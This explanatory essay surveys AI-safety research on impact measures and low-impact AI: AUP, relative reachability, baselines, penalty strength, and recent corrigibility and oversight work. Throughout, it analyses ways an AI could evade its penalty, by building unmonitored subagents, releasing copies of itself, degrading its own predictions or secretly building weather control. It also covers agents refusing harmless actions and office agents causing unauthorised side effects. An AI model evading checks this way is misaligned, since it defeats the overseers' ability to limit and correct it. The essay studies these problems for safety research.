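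The agent could also ask. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. Bad offsetting involves such a conflict, since saving the vase earns the reward but breaking it lowers the penalty. The robot could ask whether its owner wants the vase back on the belt, and the owner could easily answer. But an AI that had cured cancer would have caused too many effects for people to answer questions about them all, so it would need some idea of which ones people care about to decide what to ask first.

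## Whether a measure can be safe and still let a capable agent be useful

With an inaction baseline, a high enough λ makes the agent do nothing, so it never takes anyone's sushi and never has an effect to undo. This prevents most of the failures that baselines and offsetting cause, but it also makes the agent useless. Rohin Shah thought researchers working on impact measures had mostly ignored this problem.

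### Shah's three-way tradeoff

Shah argued that an impact measure can hardly have all of these properties:

- It is value-agnostic.
- It is safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe.
- It is useful, meaning that the AI can still do useful things.

He expected a strong tradeoff between usefulness and the other two. To illustrate, he described a deliberately bad measure. Suppose an agent's task is worth at most 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and the designers subtract 2 for any behaviour except doing nothing. Acting scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent never acts. The measure contains no information about human values, and the agent never does anything catastrophic.

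Shah checked this measure against Turner's 2018 list of properties that a good impact measure should have. By his count, it met all of them except expressing a natural concept. He was a little generous, because the list also includes responding to how large and how irreversible an effect is, which a flat penalty of 2 doesn't do. Shah counted these items as met because the agent never chooses a larger or less reversible effect anyway. He thought the list should also require that the AI be able to do things.

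Turner replied that the bad measure did not satisfy his list, as Shah had admitted. He also said that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP makes impossible to pursue. AUP rules out some ways of reaching a goal, but the goal becomes unreachable only if AUP rules out all of them.

They also disagreed about safety. Shah imagined a world in which people cared enormously about AI not beating them at the board game Go. Building AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players, arguably has very little objective impact, so a value-agnostic measure would permit what these people consider a catastrophe. Shah suspected that people in that world would also have arguments for why building AlphaGo was clearly high-impact. Turner answered that this criticism didn't seem falsifiable. He hadn't seen a terrible scenario with a low objective impact, and he asked for one.

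A single value-agnostic measure that was both safe and useful would refute Shah's claim. But showing that a measure is safe for a very capable agent would take an argument that covers every plan the agent might find, and nobody has one.

Armstrong's yellow light example proves a stronger version of the claim, that a value-agnostic measure would have to forbid every action to be safe for all possible populations, whatever they valued.

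This proof doesn't apply to a measure that only has to be safe for humans. Humans don't have arbitrary values, and a measure might protect what they care about without containing any information about it. So for human values, Shah's claim is a conjecture, and he presented it as an expectation. The evidence for it is mostly that people keep finding problems with proposed measures.

In Shah's account of his discussions with Turner, he would typically point out a strange case, and Turner would answer that another part of the design dealt with it. Shah would then say that he saw no reason to think this part captured the underlying concept, so he expected more strange cases. He said an argument covering all possible cases would change his mind. This standard seems right for a superintelligent AI that would search for exceptions, but it is too strict for a warehouse robot.

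Another participant gave a different kind of answer to Turner's request. People want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI. The participant's default bad scenario was a world that AI changes faster and faster, until people no longer understand it or know how to steer it. It is hard to see why this scenario has a larger objective impact than the help people wanted, or which agent's penalty would prevent it.

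Turner replied that a good measure would limit how much each agent could change the world, which would slow the change. He added that low-impact AIs might answer technical questions that helped people solve alignment. He acknowledged that using the answers would not be low-impact, but said he planned to explain a way around this.

### When every action looks enormous

A safe measure is most likely to make an agent useless in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow into large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should count as low-impact, because many minor things could have swung the election.

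A measure that compares what happened with what would have happened assigns a huge impact to almost everything an agent does, because even small actions eventually change the weather. Suppose any movement by a delivery robot changes the weather enough to bring its measured impact to the maximum of 100. The robot gets a reward of 10 for taking the road and 11 for driving through a greenhouse. Wrecking the greenhouse can't raise the impact any further, so the measure gives the robot no reason to take the road.

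| λ | Road | Greenhouse | Do nothing | What the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 10 | 0 | Greenhouse |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Greenhouse |
| 0.12 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

Lindner and colleagues describe two outcomes, in which either the agent does nothing or the penalty is too weak to prevent side effects. They add that this problem is serious only if the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving. If only firing a weapon had chaotic effects, a penalty that stopped the agent from firing it would hardly interfere with its normal work.

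In Yudkowsky's more sinister version, an AI that will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does loses nothing by arranging it to suit itself, for instance by directing lightning at a target. It might also secretly build a weather-control system during one task, so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

He worried that tests wouldn't reveal this. A weak AI with a simple picture of the world sees few effects from most of its actions, so the penalty works as intended. A more capable AI might realise that everything it does affects everything else, and then all its options would get the same maximum penalty.

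Armstrong and Levinstein's first remedy is to describe the world coarsely, using varied features that designers choose, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values for every feature would count as the same world. Armstrong and Levinstein would want millions or even billions of features, so that the AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody would have to measure the features, because the AI would estimate its own effect on them.

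Lindner and colleagues point out that a coarse description doesn't make the weather any less chaotic, and that the effects of that chaos can still show up in coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka next year. A very capable AI might also do better with a more detailed description, and if it switched to one, its designers would no longer control the level of detail.

The better remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein define the penalty as:

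impact = the largest value, over all combinations of features, of |P(combination if the AI is on) − P(combination if the AI is off)|

Suppose the only feature is who wins the election. Before breakfast, the AI predicts that Alice has a 50% chance of winning whether the AI is on or off, so the impact is 0, even if the apricots end up deciding the result. Now suppose the only feature is whether a hurricane hits a particular city this year, which has a 2% chance if the AI is off. If the AI just drives around, the chance stays at 2%, but if it steers a hurricane towards the city, the chance rises to nearly 100% and the impact is about 0.98.

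This separates deliberate harm from chaotic noise without any information about which one people mind. But the exact formula seems to fail when there are many features. Suppose each of 100 features is equally likely to be "high" or "low" if the AI is off. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the AI takes complete control of ten features, each combination that remains possible has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The largest difference in probability, and therefore the penalty, is still almost zero.

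Comparing the ten features separately would give a difference of 0.5 for each. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their formula could work, and one of these might avoid the problem.

Yudkowsky also objected that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with the AI's knowledge of it. He asked whether an AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends on which features the measure tracks. If the poison will kill ten people in a city of a million, each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.001 percentage points, but the expected number of deaths rises by ten. A measure with a feature for total deaths would detect this, but one that treated each resident separately would barely register it.

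The measure also has to use the AI's own probabilities. An AI that could predict the weather perfectly would know which breakfast would lead to Alice's election, so its penalty would be large again. Lindner and colleagues don't want to limit an agent's ability to predict, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

An AI could also lower its penalty by making its predictions worse. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that modifies the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They note that an AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think an agent has an even stronger incentive to tamper with its own picture of the world than with its reward, and say that little research on impact measures deals with this. When Lindner and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they knew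 of no one who had turned the comparison of probabilities into a working method.

### Finding a useful penalty strength

Even with a good measure, designers have to choose λ, and the obvious method is to lower it from a high value until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower λ a million times while the AI does nothing, and that the next step might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous.

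Suppose a reasonable plan has a task value of 0.5 and an impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan has a task value of 1 and an impact of 10.

reasonable plan = 0.5 − λ

catastrophic plan = 1 − 10λ

doing nothing = 0

The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.5, and the catastrophic plan beats the reasonable one once λ is below 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 0.056. So any λ between 0.056 and 0.5 gives the right behaviour. But if the catastrophe has an impact of only 2, it scores 1 − 2λ, exactly twice the reasonable plan's score, so the AI goes straight from doing nothing to causing a catastrophe as soon as λ falls below 0.5.

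Lindner and colleagues point out that designers who lower λ by a fixed amount each time might always jump from a value that makes the agent do nothing to one that makes it unsafe. In the first example, lowering λ from 2 to 1 to 0 skips the whole useful range.

Turner proved a result that tells designers when this can't happen. He calls a range "buffered" by α if no catastrophe can become the best plan until λ has fallen to 1/(1 + α) of the value at which the AI starts choosing a reasonable plan. If task values run from 0 to 1, there is a buffer of at least α whenever:

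(impact of the smallest catastrophe) ÷ (impact of the largest reasonable plan) ≥ (1 + α) ÷ (value of the best reasonable plan − value of the worst)

In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3. The buffer is at least 2, since (1 + 2) ÷ 0.3 = 10. λ can therefore fall to a third of the value at which the AI becomes useful before a catastrophe is the best plan, so designers who halve λ at each step can't skip that range.

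This is a useful answer to the worry about sudden jumps. If no plan can be worth more than 1, the designers need only rough limits on four numbers. They don't have to know every plan available to the AI or how much its task reward overvalues a catastrophe. Without this cap, the result fails because a large enough mistake in the reward can outweigh the penalty, as in Vaniver's objection.

But Turner assumes what the critics dispute, that the measure gives catastrophes a much larger impact than reasonable plans. The result applies to any measure, good or bad. If chaotic effects gave every action an impact of 100, the ratio on the left would be 1, and the result would not guarantee any buffer.

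The buffer is also relative, so designers can't use it to choose their first λ. If that λ is too low, the AI may cause a catastrophe on its first run. Turner suggests, as he did for AUP in 2018, starting with a budget equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time.

Naiff and Goel also warn that people may not recognise when they have left the safe range. An AI might foresee a harmful effect decades away that its designers can't see, so they could lower λ too far while everything still looked fine.

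Armstrong and Levinstein thought that in many cases no λ would work. Once people know that an AI has done something, they report and discuss it, which might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. The AI would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

They suggest a way around this that resembles Armstrong's sealed box with a noise generator. Suppose an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, or a random process picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock later outperforms the others, the designers announce that the advice was good. The AI has to minimise the difference between the world where it was on and the world where it was off, given that the announcement is made in both, so getting rich doesn't count as impact.

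The random process would pick the best stock one time in a thousand. The AI can raise this chance greatly, but only by producing an outcome that might have happened anyway. That is quite useful for choosing stocks but seems much less useful for something like Yudkowsky's identical strawberries, because a random process would essentially never produce them and there would be no ordinary world to compare with.

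AUP's paperclip budget can also make an agent less useful. Shah imagined a case in which people understand and accept the small action that sets the budget, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent's average ability to achieve its goals is 0.5, and making the paperclip changes it by 0.001. Another action that raises the chance of being switched off by one percentage point would lower the average by 0.005, five times as much. An agent allowed only as much impact as making the paperclip would refuse that action, however harmless it was.

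Designers could raise the budget to five, but whether this is safe depends on what else the agent could do within that budget. Turner saw the same sensitivity as a benefit, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid actions that people would disapprove of.

Turner's later version, which penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own main goal, drew a similar objection. One commenter, crediting Shah, predicted that, depending on λ, the agent would either do nothing or pursue its goal almost without restriction. The commenter also pointed out that an agent with no auxiliary goals has no reason to spare a vase that doesn't affect its main goal. So the version that Turner designed for superhuman agents does little to prevent ordinary side effects.

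### Leaving the power to a subagent

A measure can also fail to be safe if the agent gets a subagent, another AI that it builds or starts, to act for it. In 2020 Armstrong examined what happens when an agent builds a subagent under a penalty that depends on the agent's own abilities, such as relative reachability or AUP.

Suppose an AI could achieve any of its auxiliary goals to a level of 0.4, and it builds a subagent that could achieve any of them to a level of 0.9. If the subagent obeys the AI, the AI's ability rises to 0.9, and AUP penalises the gain. But the AI could instead build a subagent that works on the main task by itself and keeps the AI's own abilities at 0.4. AUP then measures no change, even though a much more powerful system is now working on the AI's task.

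Naiff and Goel stress that this works only if the agent doesn't control the subagent once it starts acting, since the subagent's actions would otherwise count as the agent's own. The agent must also build the subagent without triggering a large penalty, which limits what it can build, but they report that these limits are loose. They see subagents as one form of a more general problem, because an agent could also persuade a human to act for it.

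A penalty on lost ability is harder to avoid by building a subagent. If the subagent smashes a vase, the AI can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, however powerful the subagent is. For the AI to avoid the penalty, the subagent would have to leave it able to reach every state it could reach before, which is what relative reachability was meant to ensure.

The protection is incomplete because, as Naiff and Goel explain, a powerful enough agent can cause large effects and still keep its ability to reach other states. For example, an AI that could rebuild a city exactly might demolish it and get no lasting penalty from relative reachability. So a measure that ignores gains in power can also protect less as the agent becomes more powerful.

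The baseline also matters. Armstrong's summary table shows whether a subagent can neutralise the penalty, and it includes measures that depend on features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, instead of the agent's abilities.

| What the measure penalises | Stepwise inaction baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in features of the world | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's ability | Yes | No |
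| Gains in the agent's ability | Yes | Mostly |

Once the agent has built a subagent, the stepwise baseline's comparison world contains it too, so the subagent's later actions look like things that would have happened anyway. Inaction rollouts could penalise the agent when it builds the subagent, but a subagent designed to stay inactive while the agent does nothing would look harmless in the rollout.

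Armstrong concluded that his results undermined the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, because AUP is meant to limit an agent's power and relative reachability is meant to preserve its options. One reply was that both measures formally have the same problem with excess power, but that it undermines relative reachability less because that measure is meant to keep an agent's power high.

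Turner had already discussed a similar case in 2018, in which a commenter imagined an AI that could release a copy of itself on the internet without giving anything up. The copy would spread through the universe using only resources that nobody else would have used, such as the output of distant stars, and would cancel any effect that the impact measure could detect.

Turner answered that such a copy would use many resources, which would change how well the AI could achieve its other goals, so AUP would penalise releasing it. The commenter replied that the copy could return resources or help with those goals until the changes cancelled out exactly.

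Turner's other defence was a rule he called intent verification. An action gets a penalty of 1.01, enough to outweigh any possible task reward, unless it makes the AI's main goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips would gain nothing by releasing a copy that made none, so the rule would forbid the release. The commenter suggested that the copy could make a few paperclips. Turner thought the rule would still work if designers could divide the plan into small enough actions, because some of those actions would serve only to avoid the penalty. He listed the existence of such small actions as an open question.

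He also pointed out that building a subagent that reliably shares its maker's goals takes effort, so the AI might do better to complete the task itself. That effort could deter an AI whose task is to make ten paperclips. It seems less likely to deter an AI that can't complete its task within its budget, because that AI has the most to gain from a subagent.

Intent verification would also work poorly with Turner's later version of AUP, which penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve its main goal. Intent verification penalises every action that doesn't make that goal easier to achieve, so an agent under both rules would be penalised for nearly everything it did.

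### Agents that each count their impact as nil

Armstrong also noticed that two AIs can have a large effect together while each one's measured impact is zero. Suppose two AIs are draining a reservoir, and each would finish the job alone if the other stopped. Draining it has an impact of 100. An inaction baseline measures each AI's impact against what would happen if that AI did nothing. Since the other AI would still drain the reservoir, each AI's measured impact is 0.

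An AI working alone could create this situation deliberately. It could build a backup AI during one task and then count its impact as nil in the next, because the backup would have done the same work. Yudkowsky pointed out that a designer could prevent this by having the AI consider its impact across all future tasks when deciding whether to build the backup. But that would give it new reasons to interfere, such as controlling the weather now to reduce the impact of later tasks, or persuading its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

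Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to make each AI act as if the others didn't exist. In the reservoir example, each AI would then compare its plan with a world in which nobody drains the reservoir, and would count the full impact of 100.

They also use this indifference to make low-impact AIs more useful. Suppose people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, since saving the Earth is an enormous effect. So the designers ask one AI, Alice, for the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one. Alice assumes that Bob is switched off, in which case the laser will miss, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact. Bob makes the same assumption about Alice, so both give correct coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid.

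The designers have decided that this large effect is good, and each AI still has a reason not to cause others, such as by escaping or hiding something dangerous in its coordinate. But the arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein say its behaviour would then become undefined. They also call indifference a patch for one problem, and warn that people stop patching a design when they run out of reasons to think it unsafe, which may happen before it is safe.

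## Whether the objections refuted the approach or left it unfinished

Continuing to patch a design makes sense only if some version of it can work. A proof could show that no measure of a certain kind can work. A counterexample shows only that one design fails, and a conjecture may be right but hasn't ruled anything out yet.

### What critics proved and what they suspect

| Objection | Strength | Proposed repair | Tests of the repair |
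|---|---|---|---|
| No AI has a low impact under every possible utility function | Proof, against measures meant to suit any values at all | Count only utility functions that humans might have | Small simulated worlds, with preferences inferred from a room |
| An agent hands power to a subagent | Counterexample to most penalties on gains in the agent's own ability | Intent verification, or measuring features of the world against initial inaction | None when proposed |
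| An agent pays to limit its own choices | Counterexample to AUP with any of the three baselines | Record the limits in the description of the state | None, and the incentive would remain |
| An agent stops changes that other people cause | Counterexample to the starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Worked in gridworlds, with a proof for worlds without chance events |
| An agent undoes its task, or leaves its mess behind | Counterexamples to initial inaction and stepwise inaction | Reward lasting success, restart the baseline, or use a causal graph | None when proposed |
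| Doing nothing is dangerous | Counterexample to both inaction baselines | Compare with a policy known to be safe | None when proposed |
| A little poison scores better than a lot of oxygen | Counterexample to measuring waste by mass | Weight the effects, or learn a penalty from feedback | Learned penalties reduced side effects in simulations |
| Chaos makes every action look enormous | Counterexample to comparing single outcomes | Compare probabilities | No working method known in 2021 |
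| λ jumps from useless to unsafe | Counterexample to lowering λ in fixed steps | Turner's buffer, or adjusting λ during use | The buffer is a theorem, and adjusting λ worked in two settings in 2026 |
| No measure is value-agnostic, safe and useful | Conjecture, for human values | A measure that is all three | Nobody has one for a very capable agent |
| Low impact is as hard as alignment | Conjecture | Learn only the values that concern impact | None when proposed |

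The counterexamples are hard to weigh because none of them ruled out another design. But the replacement designs often had new faults, as happened when one baseline replaced another.

Optimists can point out that the people who proposed several of the repairs never tried them. Pessimists can reply that every design has shown new faults, as one would expect if no simple formula captures low impact. These repeated faults seem like fairly good evidence against a simple formula, but much weaker evidence against a measure that learns part of its content from people.

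### What the researchers concluded

Turner asked about reasons for pessimism in 2019 in response to Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's research. Habryka wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He supported the grant because he liked how Turner did research and people he trusted were excited about the work.

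Turner separated two reasons for pessimism: measuring impact might be too hard, or a full solution might not help much. One contributor gave the first reason, claiming that lowering impact is the same task as alignment. A vase that a robot avoids breaking might later injure someone who might otherwise have become a dictator. So the contributor thought nobody could calculate the vase's real impact without following its consequences forever and knowing what people value.

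This argument proves too much, because it would also imply that nobody can tell whether breaking a vase is a small matter. People judge this by considering only the effects they can foresee.

A more detailed answer ranked several concerns, the biggest being that things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, would dominate the measure. An agent that couldn't see air molecules would avoid this problem but might also miss a poisonous gas. The contributor suspected that no measure could be both useful and value-agnostic, but didn't think this was very important. The contributor cared more about whether designing a measure was easier than learning human values in general, and thought that Shah's method of inferring preferences from a room plausibly met this standard. The contributor also suggested trying impact measures on Atari games to find out whether the other problems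 would make the approach unworkable.

Someone else pointed out that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes. If an AI were safe only because of AUP, people couldn't trust it with ordinary jobs such as inventing a better product, because it might still do a lot of damage short of a catastrophe.

In 2020, at the end of *Reframing Impact*, Turner wrote that he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, but he still thought the research was worth doing because it had made him less confused. For example, people used to argue about whether intelligent systems seek power by comparing them with chimpanzees. After his work on power, they could ask more precisely for how many reward functions the best policy involves gaining power. He was also surprised that preserving the ability to pursue one arbitrary goal had prevented side effects in SafeLife.

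Turner later added a more basic criticism to the top of that post. He had treated a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, which he now considered a misconception. In his later view, rewards strengthen or weaken patterns of behaviour during training, and the trained system need not want reward.

An agent trained with a perfect penalty might not end up with low impact as one of its goals. This matters for nearly every example of a robot comparing scores, since those examples assume that the robot maximises its total reward. The criticism has less force if a system calculates the penalty each time it chooses an action, because the penalty then affects the choice directly.

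Krakovna was more hopeful on AXRP in 2021, though she listed much unfinished work. She would have been surprised if the best impact measure did not include some idea of preserving options, but she was much less sure about baselines and thought there might be no elegant answer. If an agent acts continuously for years, the initial inaction baseline compares the world with one that becomes less and less relevant.

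She also wanted a definition of interference that works when outcomes depend on chance, and a way to deal with butterfly effects, in which tiny actions have large consequences. One suggestion was to make agents easier to understand. If an agent serves someone apricots to influence an election, that person could ask why it didn't serve the biscuits he wanted. She didn't know whether this would work.

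Krakovna wanted experiments with a simulated robot that walks around a realistic room without breaking the vases, then with one that cooks dinner without breaking the dishes. She warned that an impact measure could give developers a false sense of security and lead them to leave out better safeguards. But she thought the concepts would be useful even if nobody ever built a measure into an advanced AI, because a reward function learned from people also has to deal with interference and delayed effects.

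In a 2021 paper, Lindner and colleagues called impact penalties a promising idea for the next generation of safe AI systems, but also described offsetting as unsolved and safe baselines for driving as an open problem. These judgements are compatible if the faults are problems that further research can solve, and the paper suggests a direction for most of them. It gives less support for its optimism, which rests mainly on early results in small test environments.

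In 2023, Naiff and Goel called low impact a promising path "at least in the medium term", while admitting that researchers had trouble even defining it. They suggested that ChatGPT already worked a little like a low-impact agent because it declined to take part in conversations that looked risky, which is roughly the do-nothing action. The comparison doesn't help the case for a general measure of impact, because people had trained ChatGPT on which answers to avoid, and users kept finding ways around the training.

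### Competition, cost and gradual change

Much of Turner's own pessimism was about whether developers would use an impact penalty, not whether anyone could define impact. A penalty takes time to implement and computing power to run, and training takes longer if designers start with a high λ and lower it slowly. Developers under competitive pressure might skip the penalty or rush the training.

He also described what happens if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, which is probably when impact penalties would matter most. Every developer would have to keep using them until someone found a way to a stable future, and the first to set λ too low or drop the penalty could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If 20 developers each had a 2% chance per year of doing this, the chance that none of them did so for ten years would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

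These problems would remain even with a perfect measure of impact, so they are not evidence that low impact is value-laden. They apply to every safety method that slows developers down, but probably more to impact penalties than to most, since they are meant to make an AI do less.

Christiano questioned what kind of disaster people should expect. He had described a world that AI changes faster and faster until people can't steer it. He thought this might end in a sudden catastrophe, but not one caused by an AI that was meant to have a small impact and had a large one. People would have very little idea what was going on, and they wouldn't feel able to stop and think because they expected everyone else to carry on. He thought it was wishful to believe that people wouldn't let things go wrong gradually, like believing that slow environmental disasters never happen.

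He thought low impact would be what people needed if they could transform the world quickly, had all decided not to, and were mainly worried about doing it by accident. He considered this situation worth planning for but quite unlikely.

Turner hoped that a good measure would keep the combined impact of many AIs no larger than the sum of their individual limits. Even with that guarantee, if people can cope with a total change of 100 per year and each AI has a limit of 0.01, 10,000 AIs can use up the whole 100 while each stays within its limit. Existing measures don't provide even this guarantee, as Armstrong's reservoir example showed.

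Christiano's argument doesn't show that impact measures fail, but if he is right about the likely disaster, a measure that limits one agent at a time solves a less important problem.

### How the verdict depends on the use

In 2019 Matthew Barnett described four ways in which an impact measure might help, and the objections matter to very different degrees in each.

An impact penalty could keep an AI cautious while it learns human values. The AI might start by washing clothes and dishes, and designers would relax the penalty as it became more confident about what people want. Much later, it might run a company. Because the designers are already teaching the AI human values, it hardly matters if the impact measure needs some of them. The danger, which Turner raised in 2018, is that the value learning and the impact measure could fail together.

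Training might accidentally produce a model with its own goals, and an impact penalty could limit the damage it does during training and testing, before anyone notices. The model doesn't have to be very useful at this stage, so Shah's usefulness objection is much weaker. But designers would have to get the penalty into the goals the model ends up with, and Barnett found it hard to imagine exactly how.

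A deployed AI that answers questions or carries out one large task would need an impact penalty to keep it from reshaping the world along the way. Nearly every objection applies fully here, because the AI has to be both very capable and useful. Barnett also expected such an AI to lose out to competitors that had no penalty.

If the goal of studying impact measures is clearer thinking, an objection can count as progress, because finding out why a baseline fails is part of the point. Barnett's example was the difference between changing the world and changing what people are able to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risks partly as events that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, which is closer to changing what people are able to do. Barnett admitted that almost any research could claim to clarify something, so this benefit alone doesn't make impact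 measures a priority.

Critics who reject impact penalties as a way to control a superintelligent AI may agree with Turner, who by 2020 valued them mainly as an aid to clearer thinking.

### What researchers built in 2025 and 2026

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, made low impact one part of a larger design. The agent maximises a weighted sum:

total = α₁ × deference + α₂ × keeping the off switch working + α₃ × truthfulness + α₄ × low impact + α₅ × task

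The weights get smaller from α₁ to α₅. Deference means waiting for a human to approve each action. The low-impact term is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world, so it uses the agent's beliefs about how well it can achieve the auxiliary goals.

The task reward lies between −B and B. Suppose B is 1, the weight on the task reward (α₅) is 1, and the weight on impact (α₄) is 5. The most the agent can gain on its task is 2, by going from −1 to 1. An action with an impact of 0.5 carries a penalty of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is more than any possible gain on the task. This capped reward answered Vaniver's objection. Small impacts are harder to rule out, because ruling out an impact of 0.01 would require α₄ to be more than 200 times α₅.

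Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make an agent fully corrigible across a certain class of environments. This does not clearly rule out impact penalties, even though a task reward minus a penalty is a single reward function. The theorem assumes that catastrophes earn a positive reward, which a working penalty would prevent. It also assumes that the agent can raise its reward by tampering with it.

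The design answers some of the older objections and avoids others:

- Subagents must inherit all five parts, so an agent can't pass its power to one without limits. This is a rule about copying, not a better measure, and it doesn't stop an agent from persuading a human to act for it. Nayebi also proves that no general method can check whether an arbitrary agent, for example one that attackers have modified, will ever break the rules.
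- The impact term assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. That removes the sushi, the falling vase and the moving car, so the design avoids the disputes over baselines.
- The proofs don't depend on a particular list of auxiliary goals. Much of the judgement about what is good comes from the human who approves actions, and the proof that people benefit assumes that this human stops the agent whenever its task would do more harm than good.

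The guarantee for tasks with many steps also requires the safety margin, which is smaller than α₄, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, which is more than 4α₄. This is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of its full value, so it barely plans ahead. Nayebi's list of future work includes extending the impact term to agents that use tools for hours.

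*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* deals more directly with the choice of λ. Its scoring functions are overseers, which can be weaker AI models, and it updates λ after each step:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if something undesirable happened and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η equal to 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and each safe step lowers it by 0.05. Nineteen safe steps cancel one violation, so λ balances at one violation in 20 steps, or 5%.

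In a modified coding benchmark, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. In text-based games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations without losing much reward. The violation rates came close to the targets in both settings. This is good evidence that designers can set λ without knowing the right value in advance, if they can tolerate some violations. The method avoids the objection about values because people supply the judgements. The guarantee also needs a safe baseline action, which not every task has.

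Other recent work avoids a general measure of impact by having people specify what counts as impact. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares each action with doing nothing, but only for parts of the world that a contract names, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. An action counts as a side effect if it changes one of these and the agent can't quickly and cheaply undo the change. This is practical for an office agent, but it doesn't protect anything the contract leaves out.

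Office agents still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% in runs where the model completed its task. The benchmark scores agents against what the user authorised, so it doesn't test whether a general measure of impact would have caught the damage.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. It builds on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child, and requires the agent to limit harm to the person it cares for before pursuing any other objective. This answers the complaint that an AUP agent has no reason to spare a vase on the other side of the planet, provided somebody there would mind losing it. But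 the agent needs to know what harms people, so the method is no longer value-agnostic.

A training experiment in *RLVP* (2026) supports part of the worry about usefulness. When a model was trained with a penalty but no reward for success, its success rate fell to zero in every run, unsurprisingly, since it had nothing to gain by acting. The paper recommends keeping the reward for results as the main signal, penalising only bad actions and never a failure to act, and giving credit when the model does the right thing instead. Its penalties are for specific violations that a program can check, so the results are weak evidence about whether a general impact penalty leaves enough room for useful work.

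This work has given the baseline problem less attention. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a baseline to judge how well an agent performs, not to restrain it. It also mentions a related 2021 proposal that compares an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. On a highway, handing over the decision would be a better baseline than letting go of the wheel, as long as the human is awake and has time to react.
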